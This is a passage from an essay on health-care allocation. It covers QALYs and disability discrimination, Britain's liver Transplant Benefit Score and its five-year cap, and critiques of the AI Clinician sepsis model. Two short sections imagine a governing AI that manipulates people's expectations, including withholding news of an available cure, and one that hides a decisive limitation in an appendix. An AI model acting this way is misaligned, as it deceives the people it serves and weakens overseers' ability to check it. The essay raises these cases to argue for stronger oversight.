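The evLYG measure also does not help people whose disability shortens their lives. Someone who would live only ten more years scores 8.5, half as much as the person without a disability. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* states more generally that treating disabled people is often less cost-effective, even when the illness has nothing to do with their disability. Harris would also object, since he denied that the person with more years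 ahead has the stronger claim. But a health service that ignored length of life altogether would value an extra month as highly as an extra 40 years.

I would therefore expect any usable measure to lose something.

### American limits and British practice in 2026

American law now restricts QALYs in most public programmes. In 2010 Congress barred Medicare, the federal programme for older and some disabled people, from using them to decide coverage or payment. In 2024 HHS issued a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. The rule bars state Medicaid programmes and most hospitals from limiting anyone's care by using a measure that values added years of life less because of disability. It does not ban quality weights for treatments that improve health without lengthening life, so it makes much the same distinction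 as evLYG.

Oregon is phasing out its ranked list, and federal permission for it runs out by 1 January 2027, according to the Oregon Health Authority's phase-out plan. In 2006 the commission began scoring each condition partly by its effect on healthy years of life. The National Council on Disability's *NCD Letter to Center for Medicaid and CHIP Services* (2022) objected to the state's use of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and in 2024 the legislature banned them from the ranking. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) told legislators that the state must also stop refusing treatments because of their place on the list.

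Britain has kept the QALY. In 2026 NICE raised the price it normally accepts for one QALY from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000, under a deal on medicines with the United States. The American government, which restricts the use of QALYs at home, thus pressed Britain to pay more for them. NICE takes its weights from the new British value set. At £35,000 per QALY, and leaving aside NICE's other adjustments, a drug that gave someone 20 more years of life would be worth up to £700,000 at a weight of 1.0 and up to £490,000 at 0.7.

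If NICE approves a cancer drug, however, a patient in a wheelchair can have it on the same terms as anyone else, because NICE does not choose between individual patients. The bias matters most for drugs whose users are all disabled, such as one that lengthens the lives of people with muscular dystrophy.

### The case for keeping QALYs

Defenders of QALYs point out that a health service with a fixed budget takes money from some patients whenever it spends more on others. Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated in 2015 that the English health service gained one QALY for about every £13,000 it spent. If it pays £560,000 to give someone 20 years at a weight of 0.7, that patient gains 14 QALYs and other patients lose about 43. Even at a weight of 1.0, the gain would be only 20. The patients who lose out don't appear in the news, and some of them are disabled too.

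QALYs also count much of what disabled people want from medicine, such as less pain and more mobility. A measure that counted only deaths would rank heart surgery above treatments for pain or mobility.

Oregon's experience also supports the defenders. The plan added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid and covered dental care and transplants for everyone enrolled. Treatments below the line made up only about 10 percent of medical spending, and health plans often paid for them anyway. *Rationing medical care* concludes that Oregon didn't really ration services or save much by cutting them. But when money ran short in the early 2000s, the state charged premiums to some of the poor people it had added. Perry and Hotze report that enrolment in this group fell from 104,000 in 2002 to 49,000. DiPrete and Coffman, who worked for the commission, blame federal officials for not letting Oregon cut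 low-ranked treatments instead. People who drop out of Medicaid lose coverage for even the highest-ranked treatments.

This is a strong argument for setting priorities openly, but a weaker one for using QALYs to do it. The National Council on Disability says it does not oppose cost-effectiveness analysis in general. A health service could compare costs using evLYG and accept its oddities.

### How disabled people rate their own lives

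Any method that gives credit for a cure still needs a weight for the disability, and people disagree about who should set it. For "The disability paradox" (1999), Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 Americans with disabilities. Of those with serious and persistent disabilities, 54 percent described their quality of life as good or excellent, which most outsiders would not have expected. Many credited their relationships, their faith or a sense of control over their lives.

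Later research found a similar gap between patients and outsiders. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues had dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods several times a day for a week. The patients' moods were about as good as those of the healthy people, who had predicted that dialysis would make them much less happy. Doctors may make the same mistake. Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues reported in 2021 that 82 percent of American doctors they surveyed thought people with significant disabilities had a worse quality of life than other people.

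One reading of this evidence is that the public is wrong, because people who imagine life in a wheelchair forget that they would still have friends, work and jokes. If so, a planner should use the higher weights that disabled people give.

On the other reading, disabled people adapt to losses that are still real. Dylan Smith and colleagues found in 2006 that people who used to have a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, rated life with one lower than people who still had one did. The former patients had lived both ways, though they may have misremembered. Adaptation is also often incomplete. Richard Lucas followed people in German and British surveys for years and found in 2007 that their satisfaction fell when they became disabled and recovered little afterwards.

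Each reading is probably right about some conditions. One person may adapt by learning new skills and finding new pleasures, which improves their life, while another may adapt by giving up on things they still have reason to want. Both might give their lives a weight of 0.9, which would greatly understate the second person's loss.

### A ruler who lowers expectations

The difference matters for a governing AI because the AI could encourage the second kind of adaptation. Suppose 100,000 of its people cannot walk, and it persuades them to expect so little that their average rating rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The country gains 20,000 QALYs a year even though they still cannot walk. Curing one of them for 20 years would then add only 2 QALYs instead of 6, so a planner using the new ratings would spend less on cures.

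In the *British Medical Journal* in 2002, Amartya Sen gave an example of how expectations affect reported health. People in Kerala, the Indian state with the highest life expectancy, reported far more illness than people in Bihar, where lives were much shorter. Kerala had better schools and clinics, so its people were more likely to recognise an illness as treatable, which means that a ruler who closed the schools might see reported health improve.

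NICE takes its weights from the general public, but this only partly protects against the effect of patients' lowered expectations. The public decides how bad severe problems with usual activities are, but each patient still decides whether their own problems are severe. Someone who no longer expects to leave the house may report no problems at all, and the questionnaire has no heading for the freedom to go out.

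Removing hope can also raise satisfaction. Smith and colleagues reported in 2009 that patients with permanent colostomies became more satisfied with their lives over time, while patients who expected surgeons to reverse theirs did not. An AI could therefore raise its people's ratings by telling them that no cure would ever come, even if it could provide one.

Inspectors could guard against this by measuring what people can do, such as how far they can walk, as well as how they feel about it. They could also ask the AI to offer the cure. Some people would decline, as some deaf people decline hearing implants, and their high ratings would be good evidence that their lives go well. If nearly everyone accepted, their earlier ratings would mainly have reflected learned low expectations.

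## Britain's liver allocation algorithm: life-years maximised over five years

There are too few donor livers, so someone has to choose between individual patients, which NICE doesn't do. NHS Blood and Transplant, the agency that runs organ donation in the UK, counted 781 people on the liver waiting list at the end of March 2025.

In March 2018 the agency began using an algorithm, the Transplant Benefit Score, to decide who is offered many of these livers. It ranks patients by how much longer each is likely to live with the liver than without it. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the aims as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The score values a year in a wheelchair the same as any other year, so it avoids the objection that stopped Oregon's first plan. Its main fault is that it counts only the first five years.

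### Two predictions and a subtraction

Before 2018 a liver usually went to the transplant centre for the area where the donor died, and the centre chose a patient, generally by need. A working group began looking for a national method in 2013. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes simulations of ranking patients by need (how soon the patient would die without a transplant), by utility (how long the patient would live after one) and by benefit (the difference between the two). In these simulations, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life overall.

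NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021, defines the score as predicted five-year survival after a transplant from a particular donor, minus predicted five-year survival on the waiting list. Survival here means the expected number of days alive, not the chance of living for five years:

Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

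Each half comes from its own statistical model, one built from the records of people who joined the waiting list and the other from the records of people who had transplants. Both models start from the survival curve of an average patient, then raise or lower the risk of death for each characteristic of the patient and, in the second model, of the donor. This gives the patient's chance of being alive on each of the next 1,826 days, and the sum of those chances is the expected number of days alive. For example, a patient with an 80 percent chance of living through all five years and a 20 percent chance of dying after exactly one year can expect 0.8 × 1,826 + 0.2 × 365 = 1,534 days.

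Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* that the original models used 28 variables, 21 about the patient and 7 about the donor. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 patient variables and 6 donor variables for the current version. These include the patient's age, blood tests of liver and kidney function, the cause of the liver disease, and the donor's age and cause of death. When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates the score of every patient with a compatible blood group and a weight within 20 kilograms of the donor's. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

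The score is used for only some donated livers. Patients who would die very soon without a transplant come first, and children have separate rules. If a donor died because their heart stopped, the local transplant centre chooses the recipient. Of the livers that reach the ordinary adult list, the computer randomly sets aside 10 percent for patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, and ranks those patients by waiting time.

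### Predicting survival without a transplant

The waiting-list model was harder to build because it had to estimate how long people live without a transplant, and most patients on the list eventually had one. Doctors also tended to choose the sickest patients, so those who remained on the list were healthier than those who left. Statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to people who were still waiting but resembled those who had received livers.

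The lack of long waits was harder to correct for. Few people were still on the list after two years, so much of the five-year curve rested on very little data. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the reason for stopping at five years: data were readily available for that period but not for longer.

A patient group objected to the limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began, but the agency kept it. Narayanan and colleagues quote the group's warning that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". The group also pointed out that young adults can lose a career or the chance of a family during a long wait.

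### Why older patients score higher

In 2024 Attia, Webb and colleagues tested the effect of age. They calculated scores for a combined set of synthetic patients and 1,808 real patients whom the Edinburgh transplant unit had assessed since 2002. All the real patients were ill enough to join the waiting list. The older and younger groups had the same median severity of liver disease on each of three standard scales.

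| Median prediction, in days | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Alive in five years with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Alive in five years without one | 263 | 861 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The older patients scored almost twice as high. Subtracting the medians gives 1,336 days for the older group and 712 for the younger, a gap of 624 days. (The median scores differ slightly from these figures because the median of a difference is not the difference of the medians.) Of the 624 days, 598 come from predicted survival without a transplant and only 26 from survival after one. Narayanan and colleagues explain that survival after a transplant matters so little because about 85 percent of patients live for at least five years after one, so nearly everyone gets close to the maximum for that half of the score. As a result, the score mostly measures need, although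 it was intended to measure benefit.

The standard severity scales don't include age, and an older body may withstand the same liver disease less well. If so, the older patients were in greater need, and the score correctly reflected that. Attia and colleagues caution that biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions inaccurate. But even perfectly accurate predictions would leave out everything after the fifth year.

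### The same two patients over a whole lifetime

A hypothetical woman of 65 and man of 35 need the same liver. Their expected years within the five-year limit come from the medians above, but the later years are invented. With a transplant, each has an 85 percent chance of living five years, after which she could expect another 10 years and he could expect another 20. Without one, she has almost no chance of living five years, while he has a 20 percent chance and could then expect another 5 years.

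| Expected years | Woman of 65 | Man of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| With the liver, first five years | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| With the liver, later years | 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 | 0.85 × 20 = 17.0 |
| Without it, first five years | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Without it, later years | 0 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
| Gain over five years | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 12.2 | 17.9 |

The five-year score ranks the woman well ahead of the man, but a full count of years ranks him first. Both rankings use the same medical predictions for the first five years.

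A good argument for choosing her anyway is that he can wait. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant ever, but a patient who misses one liver may get the next. Suppose he has a chance *p* of getting another liver in time and she has none. Choosing her first gains 12.2 + 17.9*p* years, and choosing him gains 17.9, so she should go first if *p* is above 0.32. That threshold seems easy to meet, since between 59 and 74 percent of adults who joined the list in each year of the scheme had a transplant within twelve months.

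The argument has two weaknesses. His next liver comes from the same limited supply, so another patient may go without it. And his score will still be low when that liver arrives, because new patients in their sixties will have joined the list. agediscrimination.info reported in 2023 that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60.

Counting whole lifetimes would be unjust in a different way. The woman would lose to almost any 35-year-old in a similar condition, and people her age might rarely reach the top of the list. John Harris's argument for an equal claim to rescue also counts against that ranking. The five-year limit protects older patients from it, though the people who set the limit cited a lack of data, not fairness to the old.

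### When cancer appeared to lengthen life

A second fault in the score affected people with liver cancer. If two patients on the waiting list were identical except that one had cancer, the algorithm predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant, so that patient appeared to need the liver less. Narayanan and colleagues quote the finding that the score rarely gave livers to cancer patients in its first three years, not counting the period when it was suspended because of the pandemic.

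The fault was hard to see in the formula because the statisticians had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, and each could look reasonable alone. It became obvious only when someone entered the same patient into both.

Patients on the list with cancer were also very different from those without it. Doctors list many cancer patients because a tumour may spread, not because the liver has stopped working. The median level of bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails, was 21 in patients with cancer and 57 in the others. The cancer model was based on only 660 patients. NHS Blood and Transplant found that the height of the model's starting survival curve varied greatly with the year chosen as the baseline, and the original model had placed all new patients in the earliest year.

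The agency's monitoring committee noticed how few cancer patients were getting offers, and a working group began revising the models after a meeting in November 2019. The group added four more years of patient data, assigned new patients to the most recent group of years, and replaced the thin data on long waits with survival curves estimated partly from other registries. The revised score, which kept the five-year limit, took effect on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the scheme began.

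Some transplant specialists thought the critics overstated the case. Raj and colleagues replied in *The Lancet* in 2023 that young patients with cancer often have stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That is a reason for caution about transplanting them early, but it doesn't explain why adding a tumour to a patient's record should lengthen their predicted life without a transplant.

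### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

The scheme worked by its own main measure. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared its first two years with the period before. Deaths on the waiting list fell, patients lived longer from the date they joined it, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. The first two results were very unlikely to be due to chance.

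The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the share has ranged from 6 to 12 percent, so the worst year was no better than the old system. The pandemic disrupted some of those years. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the score, because the agency moved from regional to national sharing at the same time, which could have saved lives under any sensible ranking.

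Attia and colleagues also found that after the scheme began, livers moved from younger to older patients, and death rates on the list became equal across age groups. Someone who thinks every patient should face the same risk of dying while waiting could call this fairer. One could reply that patients with the same risk of death can still have different amounts to lose, since the man in the example stands to lose more years than the woman.

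### Could a young patient reach the top?

The dispute became public in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver transplant. She had learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, nobody could override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service how the score worked, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison, that showed how much her age counted against her.

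Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant called similar claims incorrect. It said that over the previous three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score because each was the patient in the country who would benefit most, and another 285 had received livers by other routes.

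These figures refute the claim that it was impossible, but they don't show that young patients had an equal chance. Showing that would require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were. Attia and colleagues' results suggest that the chance was far from equal for patients with similar blood tests. Patients normally need a score of 49 on the British scale of liver disease to join the list. Some older patients could reach a benefit score that made an offer likely with a disease score below 49, whereas many younger patients needed a disease score above 60.

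Trivedi also said that patients found the age effect especially unfair because young people were often born with liver disease, while older people had more often damaged their livers by drinking. This is an argument about who deserves a liver, which the score doesn't measure. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked 172 British adults which predictions an allocation system should use. More than three quarters accepted predictions of future drinking, but only 21 percent accepted predictions of a patient's contribution to society, a factor the patient group had mentioned in 2015. The five-year limit leaves out years of life that the scheme was meant to count, and this objection doesn't depend on who deserves a liver or who contributes to society.

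### The alternatives have faults too

Most countries rank patients by how soon they are likely to die, often using MELD, a formula based on blood tests. Attia and colleagues found that neither the American programme nor Eurotransplant, through which eight European countries share organs, gives priority by age. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* warns that, without a limit on how ill a recipient may be, putting the sickest first will give some livers to people too ill to survive long after the operation.

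MELD also underestimates the danger to cancer patients whose livers still work, so American doctors give them extra priority. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* reports that this priority was too great, leaving cancer patients with shorter waits and lower death rates than others. It recommends a benefit score that uses one model for both groups. Another problem with Britain's old system was that a patient's chances depended partly on where donors died.

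Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the agency could reduce the age bias by collecting longer-term data, requiring the ages of recipients to match an agreed distribution, or removing age from the formula. Longer-term data would improve estimates of survival after a transplant more than estimates of survival on the list, because few people wait long enough to provide it. Setting a distribution would make the moral choice most explicit, but somebody would have to defend the numbers. Removing age is the simplest change. However, if age does raise the risk of dying on the list, some older patients who would have lived under the present score would die.

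### Years of waiting that count as survival

Patients also object that the score counts years on the waiting list as if they were good years. The longer a patient is likely to survive on the list, the lower their score, even if they would spend that time very ill. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient charities asked the agency to take quality of life into account. One patient had waited more than three years, too ill for most of that time to do anything but nap on the sofa. Another, who was 27 at transplant, had planned a way to end their life if things got any worse.

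Weighting the years by quality would narrow the gap between old and young but not close it. Suppose a year on the waiting list has a quality weight of 0.4 and a year after a transplant has 0.8. Over five years the woman in the example gains 4.4 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 3.2 QALYs, and the man gains 4.3 × 0.8 − 2.4 × 0.4 = 2.5. She still comes first, but her gain is about 30 percent larger than his instead of nearly double.

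### The review of 2025 and its aftermath

A formal review of the scheme produced draft recommendations in September 2025. PSC Support, a charity for people with a bile duct disease that often begins in their twenties or thirties, describes many of them in its response, *NLOS*. The review proposed replacing the benefit score with a need-based score that would include quality of life and would not use age as an unadjusted variable. It proposed that patients whom the new score served badly could receive extra points. It also called for an appeals process and a calculator that would let people work out a patient's priority.

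The present score already mostly measures need, so ranking by need gives up less than it might seem to. Adjusting for age without ignoring a real risk to older patients is harder. So is measuring quality of life, for which the review found no well-tested questionnaire in this setting.

Change has been slow. PSC Support complained that, after more than five years, NHS Blood and Transplant had still not made some agreed adjustments. In November 2025, the agency's statisticians were still working out the effect of the recommendations, according to its *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe, a liver specialist in Leeds who co-wrote Attia's critique of the score, is now helping to replace it. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in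 the United Kingdom* (2026) still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

### How deaths can fall while lost years rise

The scheme could succeed and still have this fault because a count of deaths gives every death the same weight. The figures below are invented and use the rounded lifetime gains from the earlier example, so each younger patient who dies loses 18 years of life and each older patient loses 12.

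| | Younger patients who die | Older patients who die | Total deaths | Years of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 30 | 70 | 100 | 1,380 |
| New system | 60 | 30 | 90 | 1,440 |

In the table, deaths fall by 10 percent while years of life lost rise by 4 percent. This is more extreme than the British case, where death rates became equal across age groups instead of reversing. Whether Britain lost or gained years of life overall depends on survival decades from now. It can't be determined from deaths on the waiting list or survival one year after a transplant, two of the main results the agency monitors.

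The agency did publish information that pointed to the age effect. Its ninety-month review reports a significant change in the ages of people receiving the livers the scheme covers, although the median age of adults joining the list hardly changed. But readers would see the change in recipients' ages as a fault only if they were considering years of life lost beyond the first five.

A governing AI could make the same mistake on a larger scale, with no intention to deceive. It could report truthfully that its allocation of medical care gained the most years of life, and mention the five-year limit only in a technical appendix. People checking its list of variables would find age, blood tests and diagnoses, all medically relevant. They would be more likely to find the problem as Meredith did, by entering a patient, changing the age and seeing how the score changed. They would need a copy of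 the algorithm that the AI could not alter, and someone with the power to change the ranking when they objected.

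## An AI trained to keep sepsis patients alive

The AI Clinician, which a team led from Imperial College London announced in 2018, recommends treatment for sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the organs start to fail. It found its own rules, whereas people wrote the formula that ranks British patients for donor livers. Its developers rewarded it only for keeping patients alive. Doctors raise a sepsis patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, but too much fluid can fill the lungs, and doctors disagree about the right amounts.

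### From hospital records to a treatment policy

In reinforcement learning, a program looks for the actions that earn the most reward over a sequence of decisions. It usually learns by trying actions and observing the results. Experimenting on sepsis patients this way would be unethical, so the AI Clinician learned from records of what doctors had done.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used records from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and assigned the patient at each step to one of 750 states, which grouped patients with similar age, blood pressure, laboratory results and other measurements. The 25 possible actions combined five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The team estimated the chance that each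 action would move a patient from one state to another by counting how often this had happened in the records. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The program then found the policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, with the highest expected reward. It could choose only actions that doctors had taken fairly often.

The team tested the policy on the records of 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States and estimated an average reward of 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI's. The AI would have given less fluid than the doctors did and used vasopressors 30 percent of the time instead of 17 percent. *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, a trade press report, reported that the system had matched or beaten doctors 98 percent of the time.

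A rough calculation shows how large the claimed difference was. The team reduced rewards by 1 percent for each four-hour step before they arrived. The Boston records averaged about 14 steps, so a survivor typically counted for about 87 and a death for −87:

average reward = 87 × (1 − 2 × share of patients who die)

The doctors' 56.9 implies that about 17 percent of patients died, close to the 16.4 percent who actually died in hospital. The AI's 84.5 implies that between 1 and 2 percent would have died. Komorowski and colleagues wrote only that even a small reduction in deaths would save tens of thousands of lives a year, and did not claim one this large. But an estimate that implies so few deaths is a reason to examine the method behind it.

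### One patient who stands in for 625

No doctor had treated anyone on the AI's advice, so the team had to estimate what would have happened from patients whose doctors happened to do what the AI would have done. Such patients are rare, and the method, called weighted importance sampling, makes each one stand in for the others. A patient's weight is a product over all the decisions in the record:

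weight = (chance that the AI picks the dose given ÷ chance that doctors pick it), multiplied across every decision

The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' rewards. Suppose a hospital has records of 400 mildly ill patients and 625 severely ill ones. The mildly ill needed two decisions each, and doctors chose the AI's dose half the time, so 100 of them received the AI's treatment throughout. Each of these has a weight of 4. The severely ill needed four decisions each, and doctors chose the AI's dose one time in five. The chance of a complete match is therefore 1 in 625, so a patient who matches has a weight of 625. Suppose all the mildly ill survive, and half of the severely ill would survive under the AI. The true survival rate under the AI would then be about 70 percent.

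| Severely ill patients who match | Weight of survivors | Total weight | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, who lives | 400 + 625 | 1,025 | 100% |
| One, who dies | 400 | 1,025 | 39% |
| None | 400 | 400 | 100% |

A single patient moves the estimate by 61 percentage points. There is also a 37 percent chance that no severely ill patient matches, in which case the AI gets a perfect result based only on patients who were in little danger. Komorowski and colleagues softened the rule by assuming that the AI would pick its preferred dose only 99 percent of the time, so patients whose doctors had disagreed with the AI kept some weight, but usually very little.

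Real records have the same problem. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) built a similar policy from the same Boston database and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had any weight in the estimate of the policy's performance. Those 25 were not typical, having stayed in intensive care for 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the treatment of only 167 patients. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, co-wrote the paper.

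### When giving no treatment looks best

*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out a comparison in the original paper. The developers built 500 versions of their model and, for each one, also estimated the value of never giving anyone fluids or vasopressors. In most versions, this policy scored higher than the doctors. Gottesman and colleagues got a similar result with one of their estimators. They explained that the only patients whose records match a no-treatment policy are those whom doctors left untreated because they were not very ill.

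Some of the policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained also recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die anyway, so the records link treatment with death and include almost no equally sick patients who weren't treated aggressively.

Jeter and colleagues then built their own version, using 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. In one patient's record, blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their program advised no treatment. They thought this was partly because the reward arrives after 90 days, so the program does not learn from it that a vasopressor raises blood pressure within minutes.

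The developers replied in Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the estimate for no treatment rests on the healthiest patients, but denied that this bias explained their result, since the AI recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave, not fewer. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model on a small part of the data and had picked out one odd patient. They stressed that the system was far from ready for clinical use.

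The reply is convincing about the odd patient and shows that the AI Clinician was not simply a policy of neglect, but it does not make the estimate reliable. A method that can rank giving no treatment above medical care may also overestimate other policies, because the patients who match them may be unusual in ways that the records do not show. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), which rebuilt the AI Clinician, found that its model predicted discharge within four hours of large vasopressor doses, which is implausible for patients ill enough to need them.

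As further evidence, the original paper reported that death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the AI's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates in the same way for their own policy, for random doses and for no treatment. In all three graphs, death rates were lowest where the doses matched, and for vasopressors the graphs were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses were small or zero, and the patients who received much larger doses were the sickest.

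### What a reward for survival leaves out

The AI Clinician receives a reward of +100 for a patient who is alive on day 90, whether that patient has walked home or will never leave a hospital bed again, and −100 for a patient who has died. Suppose one treatment keeps 80 of 100 patients alive, with an average quality weight of 0.8 afterwards, and another keeps 82 alive at 0.5 because it damages their kidneys and hands. Ignoring discounting, the average rewards are 60 and 64, so the program would select the second treatment. If all the survivors live through the next year, they would have a total of 64 QALYs after the first treatment and 41 after the second. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) lists the quality of a patient's life after recovery among the things that treatment decisions affect.

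The reward also leaves out everything after the 90-day cut-off, as Britain's liver score does after five years and some hospital ratings do after a fixed period. Someone who dies on day 91 counts the same as someone who recovers fully. The cut-off matters a good deal in sepsis. In the Boston records, 11.3 percent of patients died in hospital and 18.9 percent died within 90 days, so about two in five of the deaths within 90 days came after the patient had left hospital. The records used for the final test had no 90-day follow-up, so that test counted patients who died after leaving hospital as survivors.

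Survival still has advantages as a reward. It is easy to record, and Komorowski and colleagues chose it because it matters to patients. Improving a short-term measure can make survival worse. For example, doctors often give extra fluid to improve a patient's blood pressure and urine output, but the fluid may harm the organs later. An AI rewarded only for good blood pressure could make the same mistake with vasopressors.

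### Later rewards and the vasopressin study

Later researchers have mostly added medical measurements to the reward. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) combines the main factors that lead to death with indicators from treatment guidelines. This gives the program feedback long before the patient survives or dies, which answers one of Jeter's complaints. It also means somebody must decide how much each measurement counts.

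The most prominent recent example is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, JAMA, 2025). Doctors may add vasopressin when norepinephrine, the usual first drug for raising blood pressure, is not enough. The program's reward combined survival in hospital with blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs lack oxygen. The program learned from 3,608 patients in California, and the team tested its rule on the records of 10,217 others. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of them, whereas doctors had started it in 31 percent. When doctors had acted as the rule advised, the odds of death were 19 percent lower.

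Kalimouttou and colleagues checked this result more thoroughly than the AI Clinician's developers had checked theirs. They confirmed, for instance, that following the rule did not predict whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour, which the rule could not have influenced. But the result lost statistical significance when they gave every part of the reward equal weight, or used two-hour steps instead of one-hour ones. An unrecorded factor could also explain the result if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the chance of dying by about 46 percent. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors had dealt with it. They also lacked information on survivors' later mental or physical condition, so even this more elaborate reward left out how well people lived afterwards.

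Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review article, mistakenly describes the study as a prospective trial in working intensive care units, but the study used only old records.

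In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, published in October 2026, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues compared the two ways of judging such a system, using a different sepsis AI. They applied weighted importance sampling to the records of 6,928 patients and estimated that the AI's advice was better than the doctors' decisions overall, but this advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems. The advantage was about the same in severely ill patients as in others, which suggests that complexity caused the problem, not severity. The team then wrote up six complex cases, and five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment. Doctors working alone chose a treatment that the experts considered optimal 47.1 percent of the time. Always following the AI's recommendation would have done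 so 31.8 percent of the time. Doctors who saw the recommendation and could depart from it reached 56.3 percent, though the improvement over working alone could have been due to chance. The cases were written descriptions, so no patient's survival depended on these choices.

### What trials in patients have found

Nobody has shown that patients live longer when an AI of this kind guides their treatment. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a May 2026 review, treats the recommendations as hypotheses that need testing in patients. The best evidence for any AI in sepsis care concerns a warning system called TREWS, which detects sepsis but does not choose doses. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when doctors acted on its alerts within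 three hours. That study was not randomised either, and doctors who respond quickly may also give better care in other ways.

Randomised trials have tested some of the ideas behind the AIs' advice. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, to receive more fluid, or less fluid and earlier vasopressors. The second strategy resembles what the AI Clinician recommended on average. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital, a measure that captures a little more of how people fare than survival alone. A specialist who reviewed the trial for the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal noted that deaths within 90 days also did not differ between the groups.

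This trial makes it unlikely that sepsis patients would do much better if doctors simply gave less fluid and more vasopressor. It does not refute the AI Clinician, which would give different patients different doses. Nagy, Hollósi and colleagues (2026) pooled randomised trials that compared personalised with fixed amounts of fluid, and stated their cautious conclusion in the title, *Personalized fluid resuscitation may reduce mortality in septic shock*.

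The evidence on vasopressin is also incomplete. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the JAMA study, notes that earlier randomised trials of the drug found no significant fall in deaths. A larger trial compares starting vasopressin at a lower or a higher dose of the first vasopressor. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a completion date of July 2026 for the main data, but the results do not appear to be public yet. The trial tests two fixed thresholds, so even a clear result would provide little evidence about the AI's more complicated rule.

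### Predicted deaths and counted deaths

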